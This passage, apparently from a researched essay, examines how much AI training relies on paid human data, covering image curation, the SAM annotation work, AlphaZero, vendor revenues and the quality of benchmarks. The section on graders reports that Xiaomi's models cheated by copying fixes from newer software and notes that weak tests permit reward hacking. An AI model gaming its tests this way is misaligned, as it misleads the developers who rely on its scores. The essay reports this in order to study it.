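Methods that use no captions also benefited from curation. For DINOv2, researchers at Meta started with images from ImageNet and a collection of landmarks, then searched 1.2 billion web images for similar ones. This produced 142 million training images, according to *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026). The search was automated, but it relied on images that people had already selected.

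Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, began with about 17 billion Instagram images. They used DINOv2 to group similar images into clusters and sampled evenly across them, which left 1.689 billion. They then added images that resembled those in chosen seed collections, as well as several public datasets. ImageNet's contest photographs, without their labels, made up 10% of the training batches. To see what the curation achieved, they trained a model on each kind of data for a shorter time and tested it on three labelled benchmarks, among others:

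| Training images | ImageNet | Plant and animal species | Paris landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 84.8 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Balanced by clustering | 85.4 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Similar to seed images | 86.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Final mixture | 87.2 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

Curation made little difference on ImageNet but greatly improved results on species and landmarks. Much of that gain came from clustering, which doesn't require anyone to name or choose the subjects. Seed images helped more on ImageNet and on species. These results are good evidence that quantity alone was not enough, but weaker evidence that people had to select the images.

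ImageNet's workers made several judgments about every picture, whereas a DINOv3 researcher could choose a seed collection once and let software apply that choice to billions. The seed collections contained years of earlier human work, but reusing that work took almost no effort.

Labels also remained useful for testing models. Siméoni and colleagues found that their model kept improving during training at naming the main subject of an ImageNet picture. But after about 200,000 steps, it got worse at marking which pixels belonged to which object, as measured on a smaller hand-labelled dataset. They added a new training term that keeps the relationships between parts of an image close to those in an earlier version of the model. Without the labels, they would have found it much harder to measure the problem or know that they had fixed it.

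Medical researchers now work in much the same way. *HERO* (2026) describes a model for cancer tissue slides that was trained with DINOv3's method in about ten days on 32 processors. *UltraBench 2* (2026) includes DINOv3 as a general-purpose baseline for ultrasound, even though DINOv3's training images came mostly from Instagram. It evaluates the model by training on labelled scans.

### Paid annotators return

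Some tasks had no free substitute for paid labeling. An image mask marks exactly which pixels belong to an object, and people rarely post masks on the web. For *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) therefore hired professional annotators to work alongside a model, SAM, and retrained SAM as the masks came in.

The annotators first clicked on objects, and SAM proposed outlines, called masks, for them to correct. As the model improved, the average time for each mask fell from 34 seconds to 14, and this stage produced 4.3 million masks. SAM then filled in the easy objects, and the annotators added 5.9 million masks for harder objects, which took 34 seconds each. Finally, SAM generated masks for 11 million images without help. People made 10.2 million masks in all, but SAM generated 99.1% of the 1.1 billion total automatically.

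Based on these times, the annotators spent between 72,000 and 96,000 hours on the masks, or around 40 years of full-time work. Making all 1.1 billion masks by hand at 14 seconds each would have taken about 4.3 million hours. When professionals corrected a sample of about 50,000 automatic masks, 94% of the originals overlapped with the corrected version by more than 90%. Mintun and colleagues released only the automatic masks, because training on them alone worked nearly as well as training on all the masks.

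SAM 3's task requires more judgment, because it has to find every example of whatever a user names, such as "yellow school bus". In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) again started with people, who checked whether each proposed mask was good and whether the model had missed any objects. The researchers then used those decisions to train language models to do both checks, and sent the failures to people for correction. People did all the checking for only the first 4.3 million pairs of images and phrases, about 3% of the 146 million in the final high-quality set, which contains 52 million masks. Models labelled a separate synthetic set of 1.4 billion masks with no human involvement.

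The model checkers were about as accurate as people. They judged masks with 77.7% accuracy, compared with 75% for people, and spotted missing objects with 81.1% accuracy, compared with 81.8%. In a test on food and drink, they helped cut the human time per image-phrase pair from 90 seconds to 23.

The smaller, human-corrected set still improved the model more than the synthetic set did. In an experiment with shorter training runs, a model trained only on existing public datasets scored 23.7. Adding synthetic data raised the score to 32.8, adding human-corrected data instead raised it to 45.5, and adding both raised it to 47.4. Carion and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the synthetic set's narrower range of images and phrases. When they made synthetic data specifically for food and drink, it eventually worked as well as human-corrected data on that subject, but only when mixed with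 human-corrected data on other subjects.

People had to do more work for each harder problem. They checked all the video data, and outlining every object that matched one phrase in a clip took about 38 minutes by hand. Starting from the model's suggestions took 40% longer, although people found more objects that way. SAM 3 also performs poorly on medical terms and types of aircraft until it receives some human-labelled examples.

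The two SAM projects fit the purchasable-input view quite well, since each hour of annotation produced far more training data as the models improved. They fit less well with the idea that human input disappears, because people kept moving to the cases the models got wrong, and in SAM 3 their corrections helped more than a much larger amount of automatic labelling.

### How AlphaGo Zero did without expert games

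AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. In 2017, its successor AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games. It won every game of a long match against the version that had beaten Lee.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi, or Japanese chess, with a program called AlphaZero. Its network takes a board position and gives a probability p for each move, along with a forecast v of the final result. A search program uses these to explore what might happen next and produces a better set of move probabilities, π. AlphaZero chooses moves for both players from π until the game ends, and the rules then give a result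 z of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training reduces

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The (z − v)² term penalises bad forecasts, and the middle term penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search. The last term, in which c is a constant, keeps the network's weights θ small.

If the network gives a promising move a probability of 10% and the search raises it to 60%, training shifts the network's probability towards 60%. The improved network then makes the next search better. AlphaGo at first needed experts' moves as training targets, but here the search produces the targets. The search also takes a lot of computation. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and only 64, of a newer type, to train the networks on them.

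After eight hours of training, AlphaZero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. It also won 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. In chess, it discovered the twelve most common human openings on its own, so it could learn at least some of what experts know without their help.

But AlphaZero relied on programmers to write out the exact rules of each game, and experts in most fields cannot provide an equivalent. The program used the rules to find every legal move and the position that would follow, and to score finished games without error. A computer could therefore play millions of practice games that worked exactly like real ones. AlphaGo Zero also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game, though AlphaZero did not need this.

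AlphaZero's skill did not carry over from one game to another. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. Besiroglu and colleagues similarly contrasted AlphaGo Zero, which plays only Go, with the far more versatile GPT-3. This contrast is a reasonable argument for building varied environments, but AlphaZero also shows that a system can learn expert skill from an environment that contains no expert examples.

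### Whether professional work meets the same conditions

Developers gave up most human examples when they had an abundant free substitute, as with captioned photographs, or an exact simulator that took little compute, as with Go. For object masks they had neither, so they paid people until models could do most of the labeling. A prediction that expert data will follow the same course is justified only if the expert work has a similar substitute or simulator, or at least a model that can take over most of the checking.

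Programming comes closest to Go because code runs on a computer exactly as it would for a user, and hidden tests can score it with little effort. Public repositories also provide many free examples. But tests measure only some of what programmers want, and Besiroglu and colleagues complain that coding tools trained on simple tests often produce software that is hard to maintain.

Some office work meets the conditions. A spreadsheet program behaves the same way in training as it does at work, and software can generate bank reconciliations with known errors. But a clone of the program doesn't reproduce the colleague who forgot to mention a refund or the customer who disputes an invoice. The web also has many finished reports but relatively few records of how people produced them, because most of those records stay inside companies.

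Law has plenty of free text, including statutes and published judgments. A model may be able to learn a great deal about the law from these, much as CLIP learned about dogs from captions. They are less help in learning to run a case, because a court may take years to decide and nobody can replay the trial with a different argument. Besiroglu and colleagues are right that no simple scoring script can test whether a model would make an effective lawyer. They propose environments that simulate reality faithfully, but a simulated judge would depend on human knowledge of how judges behave.

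In medicine, the vision precedent already applies to scans and tissue slides, because hospitals hold huge numbers of unlabelled images that suit self-supervised learning well. The Go precedent is harder to apply to choosing a treatment. A patient's records show what happened after the treatment the doctor chose, but not what would have happened after another one, and no simulator of the human body is nearly as exact as a Go program.

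For much professional work, SAM 3 is probably a better precedent than AlphaGo Zero. A laboratory could pay lawyers to judge answers, train a model on their decisions and send the lawyers only the difficult cases. The savings might be smaller than with SAM 3. Most people can see whether a mask covers a bus, but few lawyers could spot a missing precedent in a long memo at a glance. Carion and colleagues also had around 10 million high-quality human-annotated examples to train their model checkers, and that many careful legal reviews would be extraordinarily expensive. But once the SAM 3 checkers worked in general, they needed only thousands of examples to match people in a new area. If legal checkers could build on general language models in the same way, the cost might be manageable.

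The precedents are also a poor guide to timing. AlphaGo Zero came less than two years after AlphaGo, which had trained on expert games, but CLIP came twelve years after ImageNet's release in 2009. Even if expert data is eventually replaced too, these cases don't show whether laboratories will keep buying it for another year or another decade.

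## Spending records for experts, tasks and compute

For now, laboratories are buying more human work every year. The figures come from leaked documents, vendors' announcements and outside estimates, and some disagree by hundreds of millions of dollars. They are still good enough to show that this spending has grown very fast and remains much smaller than spending on computing power.

### What the suppliers of experts earn

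The best figures are for Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write and grade training material. Its gross revenue, before it paid its contractors, was $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents seen by The Information (*Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*). That was 70% more than in all of 2025, so 2025 revenue was about $361 million. About 91% of the half-year total, $559 million, came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build.

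Much larger numbers also circulate because start-ups often report annualized revenue, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Mercor told Fortune that its annualized revenue had reached $2 billion (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). That is $167 million a month, compared with an average of $102 million for the half-year. Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, puts Mercor's annualized revenue at $34.6 million at the end of 2024, $760 million at the end of 2025 and $3 billion at the end of October 2026. The end-of-2025 figure is about twice what Mercor took in during that year, so adding one company's annualized revenue to another's yearly revenue can badly inflate a total.

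Contractors receive about two-thirds of the money, according to a Chinese summary of the same documents (茄子, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, 2026). That would be about $409 million in six months. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026), but many kinds of work must pay far less. At an assumed average of $100 an hour, the money would cover 4.1 million hours, or about 4,000 people working full-time for the half-year. By comparison, the annotators for *Segment Anything* spent less than 100,000 hours on their masks.

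Mercor's chief executive describes a much larger workforce. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) announced in November that the company had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation and had more than five million experts in its network. Divided among five million people, $409 million is about $82 each, so most of them probably did little or no paid work in that period.

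According to the documents, Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was also 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company expects 56% by 2030, though it made that forecast in a pitch to investors. If the forecast is right, revenue will grow faster than the expert labour behind it.

Revenue estimates for two older suppliers conflict. Surge AI had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, according to Dataconomy. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put its annualized revenue closer to $1 billion in January 2026. A fall in sales would be surprising when laboratories were looking for new suppliers, so one of the figures is probably wrong. Kourabi and Patel put Scale AI's 2024 revenue at more than $1.4 billion, while Bloomberg reported about $870 million.

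Scale expected sales of $2 billion in 2025. Then Meta absorbed most of the company, and several laboratories stopped using Scale so that Meta would not see which data they wanted most. Some of their work presumably went to Mercor and Surge, so Mercor's growth overstates the whole market's growth, though by how much is unclear.

Will DePue's *A Stargate for Data* estimated in July 2026 that laboratories were paying vendors roughly $7 billion a year in total, but it gives no breakdown. Mercor's $2 billion and Surge's $1 billion or so leave about $4 billion for Scale, other recruiters such as Handshake and Turing, sellers of existing datasets, and companies that specialize in environments. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 environment companies, most with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. If 35 such companies each had two customers paying $1 million a quarter, they would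 earn $280 million a year in total. The $7 billion estimate is therefore possible, but much of it depends on companies whose sales are not public. DePue also expects spending to pass $100 billion a year by 2030, which means it would have to nearly double every year.

Chinese laboratories are part of this market too. Kourabi and Patel think Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to American-built environments accounted for much of the improvement in the two companies' models in late 2025. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win more customers there, including Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

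### What OpenAI and Anthropic planned to spend

OpenAI once expected its data costs to fall from $500 million "this year" to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. The forecast seems to be the one in Weinberg (2024), *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026*, which The Information published in October 2024, although PC Gamer presented it as new. PC Gamer's figures for predicted losses and cash spent so far match those in an account from the time, The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show*, so "this year" almost certainly means 2024.

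The forecast has not held up well. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel believed that OpenAI was spending more on data than Anthropic and many other laboratories. OpenAI had bought hundreds of website replicas to train its ChatGPT Agent product, and it was setting up its own team to manage human data, partly to avoid paying vendors' margins. If the team succeeds, OpenAI could eventually pay vendors less, as predicted, without using less human work.

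OpenAI's computing forecasts were also wrong, by a far larger amount. In October 2024 it expected training to cost $10 billion in 2026. By September 2025 it had raised that forecast to $19 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. In 2026 it expected training to cost $30 billion, according to The AI Daily Brief, citing a Wall Street Journal article.

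The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The report does not show that Anthropic went on to spend the money, although the figure is often repeated as though it had. Kourabi and Patel describe Anthropic as an aggressive buyer that is often the first customer of new environment companies and sometimes advises them on how to build the environments. They suspect that it wants many competing suppliers to bring prices down.

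A billion dollars is small beside Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put those at roughly $800 billion after reading the registration statement that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. Dividing one number by the other would be misleading, because the commitments presumably run for many years and include chips used to answer customers' questions, which Anthropic would need even if it never trained another model.

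### Prices for tasks and replicas

The people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but that is rare. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and five million tasks.

Environments are priced separately. Kourabi and Patel put the cost of replicating an ordinary website at about $20,000, while one of Barber and Denain's sources mentioned around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Even 300 ordinary website replicas would cost only $6 million, so most of a billion-dollar budget would have to go to tasks or to much more elaborate environments.

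A laboratory pays about four to five times as much for exclusive use of an environment or task, roughly what the vendor could otherwise earn by selling it to four or five laboratories. The premium makes spending a poor measure of human effort. For example, an expert might spend ten hours on a task that sells for $1,000. The vendor receives $4,000 whether it sells the task to four laboratories or to one exclusively at four times the price, and the expert has worked ten hours in either case.

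Laboratories can also reuse these purchases. Kourabi and Patel note that a website replica is a one-time purchase that serves later models too, and that laboratories feed the records of earlier attempts back into training. Computing time, by contrast, can be used only once. Charging the full price of a replica to the first model trained on it therefore overstates that model's data costs and understates the next model's.

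### The ratio of labelling to compute

By contrast, Zhu and Kang estimated in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that labelling cost 3.1 times as much as training compute in 2024.

For labelling, they added up revenue estimates for the major companies, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. For compute, they added up the reported costs of training leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large and Grok 2. They counted only the marginal compute cost of each final training run, which left out the cost of building data centres and all earlier research.

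The two sides of the ratio therefore cover different things. The vendors' revenue includes sales of data for experiments, tests and models that were never released, as well as sales to customers who trained none of the models on the list. The compute figure includes one successful run per model. With Bloomberg's figure for Scale and Dataconomy's for Surge, the labelling total would be about $2.1 billion, so a ratio of 3.1 would imply only about $680 million for all the final runs together.

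The $19 billion that Barber and Denain describe as OpenAI's research and development compute for 2026 includes the failed experiments that precede a good training recipe. The table compares OpenAI's compute alone with what vendors earned from all their customers, which makes spending on human data look larger relative to compute. The 2025 row adds together Scale's expected $2 billion, Surge's 2024 revenue and Mercor's $361 million. Scale's figure is probably too high because the company lost major customers during the year.

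| Year | Spending on human data | Spending on compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Major labelling companies' revenue | Final training runs of leading models | 3.1 |
| 2025 | Scale, Surge and Mercor: about $3.6 billion | OpenAI's training and research: over $9 billion | Below 0.4 |
| 2026 | All vendors: about $7 billion | OpenAI's training and research: $19 to $30 billion | 0.23 to 0.37 |

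The last two rows leave out the laboratories' own data teams, which could be large. xAI has hired its own tutors since it began. But even if OpenAI were the vendors' only customer, it would have to spend at least $12 billion internally on human data in 2026 to match its compute spending. Including compute spending by Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI would lower the ratios much further.

Each denominator suits some purposes. A company that already has a working recipe and wants to train one more model might care mainly about the final run. It should then count only the extra data that model needs, which is much less than a year of the whole industry's labelling. All research compute is the better comparison for judging whether progress depends more on people or on chips, because experiments are part of how laboratories make progress.

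Zhu and Kang also reported that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. They attributed most of the labelling growth to Mercor and did not expect such growth to last. However, it is very unlikely that total labelling costs grew 88-fold. If the companies earned $2.1 billion in 2024, they would have earned only about $24 million in 2023, which is very hard to believe of a group that included Scale. Mercor was also far too small in 2024 to account for such a large increase in the total. The figure may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates, which can give a tiny company as much weight as a huge one.

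### Prices for data that nobody bought

Zhu and Kang added two cases in which the developers had published both the amount of data and the cost of training. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 140,000 samples for reinforcement learning and about $500,000 of compute. At an assumed $100 a sample, the data would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns ordinary questions into database queries, used 600 samples and $360 of compute. At the same price, the data would cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the compute. They pointed out that even at a tenth of this price, data would still cost about 3 times as much as compute for MiniMax-M1 and 17 times as much for SkyRL-SQL.

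Zhu and Kang do not show that anyone paid $100 a task. The price is reasonable for a task that a laboratory commissions, since Barber and Denain's sources paid at least twice that. But MiniMax gave no labelling cost, and Zhu and Kang said that their estimate applied if people had labelled the data, rather than another model producing it. The ratio of data cost to compute cost is very sensitive to the assumed price. The two would be equal at $3.57 a sample for MiniMax-M1 ($500,000 / 140,000) and 60 cents a sample for SkyRL-SQL ($360 / 600). Developers who reuse public questions with known answers, or have a program generate questions, could easily pay less.

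The compute figures are also very small because they cover only reinforcement learning. Both teams started from pretrained models, and pretraining those models cost far more than $360 or even $500,000.

The assumed price of training tasks can differ widely from what a developer actually pays. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, the website where programmers share code. Commissioning that many tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost between $5 million and $49 million, but software can find them automatically. Kourabi and Patel describe a pipeline that started with 450,000 proposed code changes, kept those that came with suitable tests, had a language model work out how to install each program, and ended up with 21,336 usable tasks. DeepSeek still depended on the programmers who wrote the code and the tests, but it did not have to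 pay them, so their work does not appear in any record of its spending.

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write the pretraining text for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at very conservative wages, the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

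The numbers are so large because training sets now contain many trillions of tokens. One trillion tokens is about 750 billion words. A person writing 1,000 words an hour would need 750 million hours to produce that many, which would cost $7.5 billion at $10 an hour.

Kandpal and Raffel wanted to show that the people who produce training data deserve compensation, and replacement cost is a reasonable starting point for that argument. It also accounts for the human writing that models learn from, nearly all of which vendor revenues leave out. But it is a poor guide to what the text is worth to a laboratory, because no company would commission a trillion words of forum posts and product reviews at full price. It would buy far less text, choose it more carefully, and put more effort into learning from small amounts of data. The estimate also has little bearing on whether models need new human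 work, because a laboratory can train its next model on the text that already exists.

### Why a large bill need not mean a large contribution

Actual purchases are better evidence than assumed prices. When a laboratory spends $1,000 on a task, its staff presumably expect at least as much benefit from it as from another $1,000 of compute. Hundreds of millions of dollars in repeat purchases would be hard to explain if the material were useless. These purchases are also evidence against the idea, which OpenAI's 2024 forecast seemed to reflect, that the need for paid data would soon shrink.

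We can infer much less from a purchase about how far a model's abilities depend on the data. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion on compute and $1 billion on tasks, or 9% of the total. If the model could not have learned professional work without the tasks, removing them would eliminate most of the gains from reinforcement learning. If the laboratory could have extracted nearly equivalent tasks from public code, removing them would delay it by a few weeks. Spending would be the same in both cases, so a low share for tasks is only weak evidence against the hand-engineering view, and a high share would be only weak evidence for it.

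Spending on data and compute has risen at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for its main releases over 18 months, from o1 to the GPT-5 series. They attribute the improvement over that period to further training after pretraining and to more compute for reinforcement learning. OpenAI was also buying large volumes of data, which they say played a key part in the same progress. Its total spending doesn't show whether the extra compute would have achieved much with the old tasks, or the new tasks without the extra compute. DePue credits focused collection of tasks and text for much of the visible progress of the past year, but doesn't measure its effect separately from that of compute.

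Current spending also doesn't show whether the work will remain hard to replace. Mercor expects foundation-model laboratories to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, down from 91%. That could mean the laboratories will need fewer experts or do more of the hiring themselves. It could also mean Mercor hopes to sell much more to banks and other large companies. If its total revenue grew fourfold, the laboratories' share could fall to a third and they would still pay Mercor more than they do now.

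## What environment builders and model reports disclose about human work

Spending records show how much laboratories pay for human work, but not what the work involves. The best sources on that are environment builders and the technical reports in which several laboratories, mainly Chinese ones, describe how they trained their models.

### What the builders say

Barber and Denain held calls with nine people and received written answers from nine more. Four others checked the findings. The respondents worked at environment start-ups, the largest laboratories and "neolabs", newer AI developers such as Cursor. The sample is small, and Barber and Denain do not say how they chose it or how many people came from each kind of company.

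Experts are apparently not that hard to find, but managing them and checking their work is difficult. One founder called this "the number one bottleneck". A neolab researcher said good supervisors are scarce, contractors need motivating, and it is hard to be sure contractors aren't using a language model to write the tasks. If they are, the laboratory may be paying for knowledge already in its own model.

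Founders have a reason to say that quality is scarce, since they charge for it, but buyers have complained too. One laboratory researcher said that vendors use AI to write buggy copies of websites, and that many environments are useless as a result. Bad tasks also waste compute. Mechanize, which sells environments itself, estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 of compute on each task during reinforcement learning, more than the price of most tasks.

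The respondents thought that creating tasks takes domain knowledge and prompting skill more than knowledge of machine learning. One suggested that a very heavy user of AI coding tools might know better than an AI researcher what models still can't do. In programming, builders are moving beyond single bug fixes to environments that imitate an engineer's normal working setup, with an issue tracker and a code editor.

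Vendors know much less about what happens after a sale. One founder said it would be hard to tell how much customers use the environments for reinforcement learning and how much they use them to produce demonstrations. So the interviews are better evidence of how people make tasks than of how much the tasks help.

### One task from idea to training

Part of the work of designing a task needs domain knowledge. Suppose an accountant proposes a task in which the model must find supplier invoices that a company has paid twice. The accountant knows that a supplier who resends an unpaid bill may give it a new number, so looking for repeated invoice numbers will miss some duplicates. The accountant also knows that two deliveries against one order can produce two legitimate invoices for the same amount.

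Someone then has to build the simulated company, including an accounts program, a folder of invoices and delivery notes, and a supplier database whose totals agree. Models now do much of this engineering. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a planning agent that decides which files and tools a scenario needs. Other agents write the files and fill the databases, and a reviewing agent checks that names, dates and totals match. The software copies run locally, so every rollout can start from the same state.

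The accountant also has to decide what the grader should count as a correct answer. The model might have to name both duplicate payments, flag no legitimate ones and leave the ledger unchanged. A program can check these criteria, but a language model would have to judge whether the written explanation makes sense. At Xiaomi, agents write such criteria themselves, starting from a survey of common professional tasks.

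The first version of a grader is rarely good enough. If it requires the invoice numbers to be in a particular column, it will reject a correct answer with a different layout. If it checks only that both duplicates are on the list, a model can pass by listing every invoice. To find such faults, Xiaomi has stronger and weaker models attempt each task, and a reviewing agent compares what they did with the scores they got. The company also creates wrong solutions that look correct and checks whether the grader accepts them.

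For programming tasks, Xiaomi uses a "hack agent" that searches for ways to cheat before training begins. In earlier experiments, its models had installed a newer version of the program they were supposed to repair and copied the fix from it. Engineers blocked the exploits the agent found and reran it until it found none. The agent discovered many exploits that Xiaomi had not seen in training and that its existing cleanup did not cover. Xiaomi still checks rollouts during training because an improving model may find new exploits.

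The last step is to check the task's difficulty. The rules of thumb that Barber and Denain heard would keep the invoice task in use as long as between 1 and about 45 of 64 rollouts succeed. If none succeed, the builders can't tell whether the task is hard or impossible. One founder solved this by having a second expert attempt the task blind. DeepSeek instead used a filter for the general office and planning tasks in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), keeping only those that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. The filter takes little human time, but it also discards sound tasks that the model can't yet solve.

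### How often experts get the tests wrong

OpenAI has measured how often tests remain faulty after experts check them. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, consists of bug reports and repairs from 12 open-source Python projects, in the same form as the bug-fixing tasks laboratories use for training. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers screen 1,699 of these tasks, with three reviewing each one, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

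OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any faults they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of those tasks, the tests required details that the request did not mention. One request was for a diagram tool to use type hints, which are notes in a program about what kind of data it expects. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests covered features beyond those requested. One request described a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a repair that had fixed three.

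OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 82 of the 500 tasks would be flawed, or 16.4%. Even that rate is high, given that experts had already done about 5,100 reviews, three for each of the 1,699 candidate tasks.

Selecting difficult tasks therefore also selects faulty ones. This is also a problem for training, because builders look for tasks with low pass rates, and tasks with broken tests have low pass rates too. As models improve and the sound tasks become easy, broken tasks will make up a larger share of the tasks that still look hard.

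A faulty test can also reward the wrong ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one task, the tests required a parameter missing from the request, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark, but retracted this advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI ultimately estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

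The best model still passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only 70% are sound, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have done so by guessing what the tests required, by reproducing the original fix from memory, or because the tests accepted incomplete fixes.

The agents found about four-fifths as many broken tasks as the engineers did, which suggests that models can take over much of the checking. They were worse at noticing weak tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Missing weak tests is worrying for training because they allow reward hacking.

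Some of the trouble comes from reusing tests that programmers wrote to check one change. Tests that people write specifically for AI models may be better, and OpenAI now wants experienced developers to build benchmarks from scratch.

### What laboratories disclose about their training sets

*DeepSeek-V3.2* includes an unusually detailed count of training tasks, while other reports give partial figures. Moonshot's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) is the earliest of the reports compared here, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) is the most explicit about where its improvements came from.

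| Report | Environments and tasks | How much models made | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2 Technical Report*, July 2025 | Over 23,000 software tools; tens of thousands of worked examples of tool use | Over 20,000 of the tools, and the worked examples | Expert annotations for mathematics and science; difficult instructions and rubrics; initial safety prompts; public code |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, December 2025 | 85,267 tasks, including 4,417 in 1,827 synthetic environments | Prompts for 54,692 tasks (64%) | Public code changes with tests; existing problems in mathematics, logic and data science |
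| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, September 2026 | Not reported | Automated production; share not reported | Records of real work and of the model's failures; public code |
| *MiMo-V2.6*, October 2026 | Thousands of general environments; total tasks not reported | Most of the general environments' contents; overall share not reported | Employees' programming requests; real documents; vendors' data; public code and confirmed security bugs |

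The 64% figure for *DeepSeek-V3.2* comes mostly from 50,275 search questions. An agent picked an obscure subject, researched it on the web and wrote a question with an answer. Other agents then tried to answer the question, and DeepSeek kept it only if a checking agent confirmed the original answer and found all the other answers wrong. This process didn't need people to write the questions, but it relied on web pages that people had written.

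The 4,417 general tasks needed even less human work. Given a category such as trip planning, an agent collected data, wrote tools for looking things up, and produced a simple task with a program to check the answer. It then made the task harder in stages. One finished task, which is laborious to solve but easy to check, is to plan a three-day trip that never repeats a city, hotel or restaurant, with a limit on the second day's meals that depends on the price of the hotel.

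DeepSeek's earlier model, V3.2-Exp, solved only 12% of 50 sampled synthetic tasks at the first attempt. Yet reinforcement learning on the synthetic tasks alone substantially improved a version of V3.2 on three tests of tool use, while training only on search and code did not. A model can therefore write useful exercises that it usually fails. This is evidence that tasks can teach a model what it lacks without being written by experts, at least where a program can check the answer. It is much weaker evidence about work such as legal advice, where checking the advice may take as much expertise as giving it.

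By September 2026, DeepSeek was training its model to write tasks, with rewards for making them difficult and free of errors. For programming tasks, one agent chooses a starting point in a real project and decides what the tests should check. A second agent prepares the software and writes the tests, and several others attempt the task. Another agent then looks for mistakes and ways to cheat, and another fixes them. DeepSeek used no new training algorithm for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* after pretraining, and it attributes "essentially all" of the gains from that stage to better data and environments.

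Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really data progress fits this account well, but DeepSeek did not isolate the effect of the tasks. It also started from a new base model with about twice as many parameters as V4-Flash. The training curves in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* show scores rising as the company used more compute for reinforcement learning, but they do not compare better tasks with worse ones at the same amount of compute.

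### The human material that remains

People mostly contribute records of real work to these newer pipelines. DeepSeek encourages employees and outside partners to use its latest model in their ordinary jobs and, if they wish, to send back a record of what happened. They don't have to write tasks or rubrics. Software then imitates the tools they used and recreates the situations in which the model failed.

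Other developers also start from a small amount of human material and have models expand it. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a report on a model for engineering work, describes a pipeline that starts with expert-reviewed scenarios from the semiconductor industry. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) uses "skills", which are written instructions for agents that people share online. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) uses a standard list of occupations to decide which jobs to cover. DINOv3's researchers used their seed images in much the same way.

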